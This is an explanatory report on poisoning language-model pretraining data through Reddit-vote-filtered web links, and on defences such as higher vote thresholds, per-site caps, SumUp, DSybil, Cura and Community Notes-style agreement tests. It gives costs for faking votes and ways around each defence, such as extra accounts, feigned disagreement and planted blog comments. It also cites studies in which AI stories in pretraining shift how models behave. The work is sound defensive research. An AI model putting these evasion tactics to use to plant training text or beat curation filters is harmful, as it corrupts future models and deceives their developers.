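Some people may want to plant text about AI, hoping that future models will imitate the AI characters in it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a corresponding fear, self-fulfilling misalignment, in which agents trained on stories of AI turning against people come to behave the same way.

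Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents about AI, about 1 per cent of the training text, then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. A model trained without these documents chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51 per cent, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. On a second set of questions, based on sources the documents did not cover, the documents about badly behaved AI made no difference, while those about well-behaved AI still helped a great deal. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the harmful action less often than the model trained without added documents.

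Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10 per cent of a 3-billion-parameter model's training documents. This made the model more likely to follow the written principles behind the reflections. The benefit shrank when post-training did not match the character the reflections expressed.

A deployed model also shows signs of this. In a statement quoted in Finn's *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), Anthropic said that when post-training had not covered a situation, Claude sometimes fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI assistant. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project predicts that this influence will weaken as post-training takes up more of the computing budget, but concedes that it knows of no formal argument linking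 a stage's share of computing to its share of a model's values.

These experiments are good evidence that developers can shape a model's conduct through its pretraining text, at least in small models and simple tests, but weak evidence that an outsider could do it with Reddit links. Tice and colleagues used about 7.5 million documents for each kind of story, and no one has shown that a few hundred would have any effect. Existing text on the subject would also far outnumber the planted stories. When the researchers tried removing text about AI and similar fictional characters from their 500-billion-token corpus, their word filter flagged 9.3 per cent of it, or about 46.5 billion tokens. Planting 250 pages of 1,000 tokens each would add about one token for every 186,000 flagged.

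## Can a vote signal be made harder to fake?

A corpus builder can make fake votes more expensive, but rules that use only the public score are either still cheap to beat or exclude most honest pages. Weighting each vote by who cast it works better in tests, but it requires records that Reddit mostly keeps private.

### A higher threshold

A link that nobody else votes on needs T − 1 fake upvotes to reach a threshold of T, so the price rises in step with the threshold. The table below assumes two cents a vote and a campaign of 250 links. Its last column shows how conspicuous the campaign becomes. It assumes that the manipulator has 100 accounts and picks v of them at random to vote on each link. On average, any two accounts then vote together on this many links:

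250 × v(v − 1) / (100 × 99)

| Threshold | Votes per link (v) | Cost per link | Cost of 250 links | Links shared by any two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $0.04 | $10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9 | $0.18 | $45 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 49 | $0.98 | $245 | 59 |
| 100 | 99 | $1.98 | $495 | 245 |

Even at a threshold of 100, the votes cost less than $500, which would not stop a company or a government. Raising the threshold increases the risk of exposure far more than the cost, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the overlap between accounts grows roughly with the square of that number. At a threshold of 50, every pair of accounts votes together on about 59 links, the lockstep pattern that exposed sellers of GitHub stars. A manipulator can hide this pattern by using more accounts, but needs about 770 to keep the average pair down to one shared link. At nine cents each, those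 accounts cost about $71.

A higher threshold would hurt honest pages much more. In Stoddard's figures for Reddit's main video subreddit in 2012, the top tenth of posts scored 23 or more, so fewer than one in ten reached 50. If about 40 per cent of links reach 3, a threshold of 50 drops at least three quarters of the pages that a threshold of 3 would keep. The remaining pages may not be better training text either, since the most popular posts on X made the worst training data in Xing and colleagues' experiment.

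### Other rules for public data

A builder could instead rank links within each subreddit and keep, say, the top tenth. This is fairer to small communities, because a good page about bees no longer needs as many votes as a link on the front page. In the 2012 video subreddit, a manipulator would have needed 22 fake votes, worth 44 cents, to reach the top tenth. However, a manipulator who creates a subreddit can fill its top tenth with their own links. The rule therefore needs a minimum community size, which excludes some honest small communities.

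Recording scores late gives Reddit time to cancel fake votes and readers time to find links that gain votes slowly. The delay loses almost no good text, but it makes the dataset less current. If 43 per cent of bought votes survived, as on X, a manipulator would need to buy about five votes per link instead of two, which would still cost only nine cents. Recording each score twice would also show whether it fell. A fall from 3 to 1 may mean that Reddit cancelled fake votes, although honest downvotes have the same effect.

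Dropping removed posts, as Dolma's builders did, is also more useful when collection is late, because moderators have had time to act. It loses some good pages that broke a subreddit's rules on subject or format. For manipulators, the main burden of removal is having to repost, and they can avoid removal by posting in subreddits with friendly or absent moderators.

For links posted several times, a builder could count distinct subreddits instead of adding up scores. One person could still post a link in several quiet subreddits, so a stricter version would require a score of 3 in each of two subreddits, from two different submitters. A manipulator would then need four votes instead of two, for a total of eight cents, but the filter would also exclude many good pages. Videos in Stoddard's data averaged 1.5 submissions each, so at least half were posted only once and would fail the stricter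 test.

Caps on the number of pages taken from each website look like better value. A manipulator with 250 pages could get around a limit of ten links per submitter with 25 new accounts, which cost about $2.30. A limit of five pages per website would require 50 sites. At an assumed $10 a year for each domain name, those would cost $500, far more than the $75 estimated for the whole cheap campaign. Fifty new sites with one owner are also easier to connect. Reddit users, for example, traced a propaganda site through its shared infrastructure. The cap would also have limited the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts posted about 12 per cent of their links to two of its own sites.

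The cap also discards good pages from newspapers and other large sites. A builder can exempt trusted sites, but choosing them is the manual work that votes were supposed to replace. Blogging platforms are also a problem, because thousands of unrelated authors may share one domain name.

### SumUp and trust between users

Some researchers have tried to limit fake votes by using the connections between users. SumUp, a system from 2009, relies on a network of links between people who trust each other, for instance because they are friends offline. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but can persuade only a few honest users to link to them. They call a link from an honest user to a fake account an attack edge.

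SumUp counts votes by sending them through the network to a trusted user, the vote collector. Each link along the way can carry a limited number of votes. If each link carries one vote, a thousand fake accounts with only three links to real users can deliver at most three votes. But this limit also blocks some honest votes, because they all have to pass through the collector's few direct links.

To relieve this congestion, SumUp gives extra capacity to the links near the collector. The collector hands out a fixed number of tickets, which spread outwards from user to user, and each link can carry one vote plus the number of tickets that passed along it. Links that no tickets reach can still carry one vote each. Attack edges are usually among these links, so each one delivers about one fake vote.

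Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the YouTube and Flickr networks and on an artificial one, adding 100 attack edges each time. The attacker got about one vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted, and SumUp still counted over 90 per cent of the honest votes. An earlier system, SybilLimit, allowed about 30 fake votes per edge. SumUp did much worse in a deliberately unfavourable case, where one of the collector's four links was an attack edge and the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector marked those votes as bad, the attacker's limit fell to 97.

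Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to real votes from Digg, with its founder Kevin Rose as the collector. Among 137,480 articles that Digg had marked as popular, SumUp counted fewer than half the votes for about 800. They inspected 30 of these by hand. Ten had an unusual number of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared, four had suspiciously few votes in total, and one was an advertisement. The other 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack.

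Digg had no list of known fake accounts to check SumUp's flags against, and Tran and colleagues did not report inspecting ordinary popular articles for comparison. New users also tend to have few connections, so SumUp may have flagged some articles that honest newcomers liked. Other evidence supports the flags. Articles for which SumUp counted a smaller share of the votes later received more "bury" votes, and in five cases a single voter was linked to about 30 similarly named accounts created on the same day.

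SumUp would do little to protect a threshold of 3, because two attack edges can deliver two votes. Even for higher thresholds, Yu, Shi and colleagues argue in *DSybil* that limits of this kind are too loose, because so few honest users vote on any one item. If each user has ten links and 0.1 per cent of users vote, an attacker who takes over 0.01 per cent of honest accounts gains as many links as there are honest voters.

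Reddit also lacks the necessary network. When Glenski and Weninger looked for friendships in its comment threads, over 99.9 per cent of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

### DSybil and voting records

DSybil learns which voters to trust by comparing their past votes with one user's judgements, without relying on friendship links between users. For a corpus, that user could be an editor who reads sample pages and marks each one as good or bad.

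Each account starts with no trust. When the editor considers a page, DSybil adds up the trust of everyone who voted for it. If the total reaches a fixed level, say 1, DSybil recommends the page. If no page reaches 1, it recommends one at random. The editor reads the page, and DSybil updates its records:

- If the page is bad, it halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If the page is good and its total was below 1, it shares 0.5 units of new trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all its voters.
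- If the page is good and its total was already 1 or more, it changes nothing.

The last rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for pages that would have won anyway.

An attacker can still slow honest voters down. If a million fake accounts vote for a good page, they share the 0.5 units with the honest voters, and everyone gets about half a millionth. But trust doubles with each further success, so an honest voter with half a millionth reaches 1 after about 21 doublings. With a thousand fake accounts instead of a million, it would take 11. Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations has an upper limit proportional to

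D × log₂(4(W + M))

rounded up at the logarithm. M is the largest number of fake voters on any page and W the largest number of honest ones. D is the smallest number of like-minded honest voters whose votes cover a large share of the good pages. Raising M from a million to 10 billion raises the limit by only about 64 per cent.

D is usually small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of all votes. In a simulated attack on a year of Digg data, each story had an average of 1,239 honest voters and up to 10 billion fake ones. About 12 per cent of DSybil's recommendations were bad, or 4 per cent if the user had started using it a month before the attack.

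Under DSybil, two votes from new accounts would carry no weight, which makes it much stronger than SumUp at a low threshold. Its weakness is that it cuts the trust of fake accounts only when someone recognises a bad page, and an editor may well approve a fluent article with one planted claim. Yu and colleagues also designed it for readers who want some of each day's good stories, not all of them. A corpus builder who trusted only proven voters would lose most pages from quiet subreddits, where few accounts have a voting record.

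### Cura and chosen curators

Cura, built for online communities by He, Gordon and colleagues (2023), predicts whether particular people would upvote a post. An administrator names some members as curators, and a small language model estimates each curator's vote from the post's text and other members' votes. With the recommended setting, the post appears in the main feed if at least half of the curators upvoted it or are predicted to.

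The researchers trained the model on almost 2 million votes by Reddit users who had made their voting history public. On a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, it predicted individual votes with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for a model that predicted the majority's vote. In a separate test on new posts, accuracy rose from 73 per cent with no other votes to 82 per cent with ten.

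Feeds chosen this way also had fewer abusive posts. In a sample from a large subreddit for teenagers, 5.6 per cent of ordinary posts broke common Reddit norms, compared with 3.5 per cent of posts chosen with all regular voters as curators and 2.5 per cent with the best-performing small group.

The Cura team argues that manipulators would lose influence because the model would learn that their votes do not match the curators' tastes. This should work against newly bought accounts, but it may work less well against patient attackers. In one simulation, the researchers took the users who had voted most like a given curator and made them all vote against that curator's real opinion. The model's predictions gradually shifted toward those votes, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The team considers this the right response when trusted members change their opinions, but an attacker who had copied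 a curator's votes for months could exploit it.

A corpus builder might appoint librarians or subject specialists and predict which links they would upvote. The choice of curators then affects what enters the corpus. The researchers found that curators from conservative and liberal subreddits picked very different political posts. The available data are also thin, since even a sample from popular subreddits averaged fewer than four public votes per post.

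### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, asks for support from people with different views. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core formula for predicting the rating that user u gives to note n:

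r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is the average rating and iᵤ is the user's general generosity. fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which usually matches left and right in politics. iₙ is the support that viewpoint and generosity do not explain, and X publishes a note as helpful only if iₙ exceeds about 0.40.

The calculation is like fitting a straight line to a graph of ratings against users' viewpoints. Suppose users at −0.5 all rate a note 1 and users at +0.5 all rate it 0. The line slopes down and passes through 0.5 in the middle, and the height in the middle determines iₙ. A thousand more ratings of 1 from the first group change nothing, because the line already passes through them. If both groups rate the note 1, the line is flat and the middle rises to 1. (The real system also subtracts average generosity and pulls extreme estimates towards zero.)

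A group of like-minded accounts therefore cannot push a note through by numbers alone, but its members can pretend to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues simulated an attack in which each account first rated other people's notes as a user with an assigned viewpoint would. A small model predicted each note's viewpoint from its text. The accounts then all rated the target note as helpful. After rating 100 notes each, 100 simulated accounts were spread over most of the scale, from −0.4 to 0.4.

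| Notes with a starting score | Could pass with fewer than 10 extra ratings, viewpoints −0.4 to 0.4 | The same, viewpoints −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (already judged unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7 per cent if fake accounts can take any position on the scale, but 7 per cent if they are limited to the range the simulation reached. Ten votes can lift many borderline notes but almost none of the worst.

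An extreme account at −1 can also raise a note's score by rating it 0, if all the existing raters are at −0.5 and rated the note 1. The 0 rating tilts the line so that it rises towards the middle.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that passing one note costs $30.50: $30 for a month's use of ten accounts with verified phone numbers, and 50 cents for ten ratings. That is over 700 times the price of getting an ignored link to a score of 3, but the attacker can reuse the accounts. If the ten accounts passed 250 notes in a month, the total would be $155, or 62 cents a note. X tries to prevent such reuse by looking for accounts that vote together and by recalculating scores without the most active raters. The simulated attack did not include these safeguards.

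The researchers, most of whom work or have worked on Community Notes, also designed a defence that X has adopted. X asks selected users to rate certain notes, calculates a separate score from those ratings, and blocks a note if that score differs too much from its regular one. Attackers can no longer rely on choosing which notes to rate. If X sampled 1 per cent of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to have enough in the sample. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from attacks on the live system.

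Attackers can also stop helpful notes from being published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published program on simulated ratings from 10,750 users. When about 20 per cent of the users marked down helpful notes from one side, the program published none of that side's helpful notes and left the other side almost unaffected. When users were strongly polarised, as few as 5 per cent had nearly the same effect. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data, so 5 per cent would be nearly 58,000 accounts, which makes suppressing a whole side much harder than getting one borderline note published.

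Applied to Reddit links, a test of agreement would drop most good pages. According to figures cited by Truong and colleagues, X has published only 8.3 per cent of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. In their simulations, the program failed to publish from about a third to over 80 per cent of helpful notes, even without deliberate manipulation. Around half of Reddit links receive no outside votes, so there would be nothing to compare. It is also unclear what opposing sides the system would find among groups such as beekeepers. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more scales could make the system treat differences in tone or humour as differences of opinion.

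### Who can see the votes

All of these methods need to know which account cast each vote. Reddit has that information, along with the time and internet address of each vote, but a corpus builder normally sees only a total. The exception is a dataset of votes from users who made them public. Cura's sample was 4.4 per cent of that dataset, which implies that the full dataset has about 45 million votes. A builder could count only public votes, but that would exclude most honest voters, and manipulators could make their own votes public too.

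A licence probably doesn't solve this. *Reddit releases new content policy locking public data* (2024) lists posts, comments, usernames and karma scores as public content, and says Reddit does not license private account details such as email and internet addresses. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* adds that partners may not use the content to identify individuals. Reddit's *Privacy Policy* gives voting ratios as an example of information the company aggregates before sharing.

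A voting ratio would still help. If a post has score s and a fraction q of its votes are upvotes, the total number of votes is

s / (2q − 1)

A score of 3 with 100 per cent upvotes means three votes, including the author's, while the same score with 51 per cent upvotes means about 150. A builder could therefore use the upvote ratio to tell an ignored page from a divisive one. The ratio would not expose two bought votes, because they look the same as two votes from real readers.

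Google may receive more than this. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* says the company gets real-time, structured content and "enhanced signals" to help it understand and train on Reddit's material. It does not say whether those signals include votes or warnings about manipulation. Reddit described the same deal as access to public posts, comments and similar content. Columbia Journalism Review (2025) puts Google's deal at $60 million a year and estimates OpenAI's at around $70 million. Reddit's privacy rules cover its partners in general, so OpenAI presumably does not receive individual voting records either.

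Reddit could provide a useful signal without naming voters. For each post, it could report how many votes it had cancelled, or how many came from accounts with a long and varied history. It could also run a version of DSybil and give partners only the result. However, vote sellers might learn which of their votes had survived, and Reddit blurred its vote totals to prevent this. Sharing the signal only with licensed companies, and only after some weeks, would reduce that risk. Companies that pay tens of millions of dollars a year are in a good position to ask for the signal, but academic and nonprofit builders are not.

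### Checks that do not use votes

Builders can also check the pages themselves for planted text. Quality classifiers and filters for improbable text catch gibberish more readily than a fluent article with a false claim. These tools also judge whole documents, so a stranger's comment can enter the corpus along with a good article, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

Reading a random sample would probably miss a small campaign. If 250 of OpenWebText2's 17 million documents were planted, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.15 of them on average. Reviewers would do better to look for combinations of warning signs, such as a new website, a quiet subreddit and a score of exactly 3.

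Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how builders process web pages, none of which they tested:

- **Treat comments separately.** The program that extracts a page's text could remove comments or apply stricter rules to them. This would stop most planted comments, but would also remove useful discussions.
- **Track provenance, meaning where text came from.** Builders could flag pages on which anyone can post without logging in, or give them less weight. In a test with the popular blogging software WordPress at its default settings, automated comments went through without a login. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments that they found, so a strict rule could exclude a large part of the web.
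- **Compare copies of a page over time.** Builders could treat a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since an earlier crawl.

Analyzing votes can't reveal whether a linked page changed after people voted on it. A dataset builder could check whether the page's text is still roughly the same as in the saved copy closest to the date of the Reddit post. This would catch many expired domains that new owners had filled with other text. It would also flag many honest updates and miss pages that contained the planted text from the start.

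Recording who submitted each link also helps after a manipulation campaign is discovered. When Reddit published the names of 944 suspected Russian accounts, a dataset builder who had kept these records could have removed the accounts' pages within minutes. EleutherAI did not keep submitters' names, although doing so takes almost no extra resources and loses no good text. Removing the pages later cannot undo the training of a model that has already used them.
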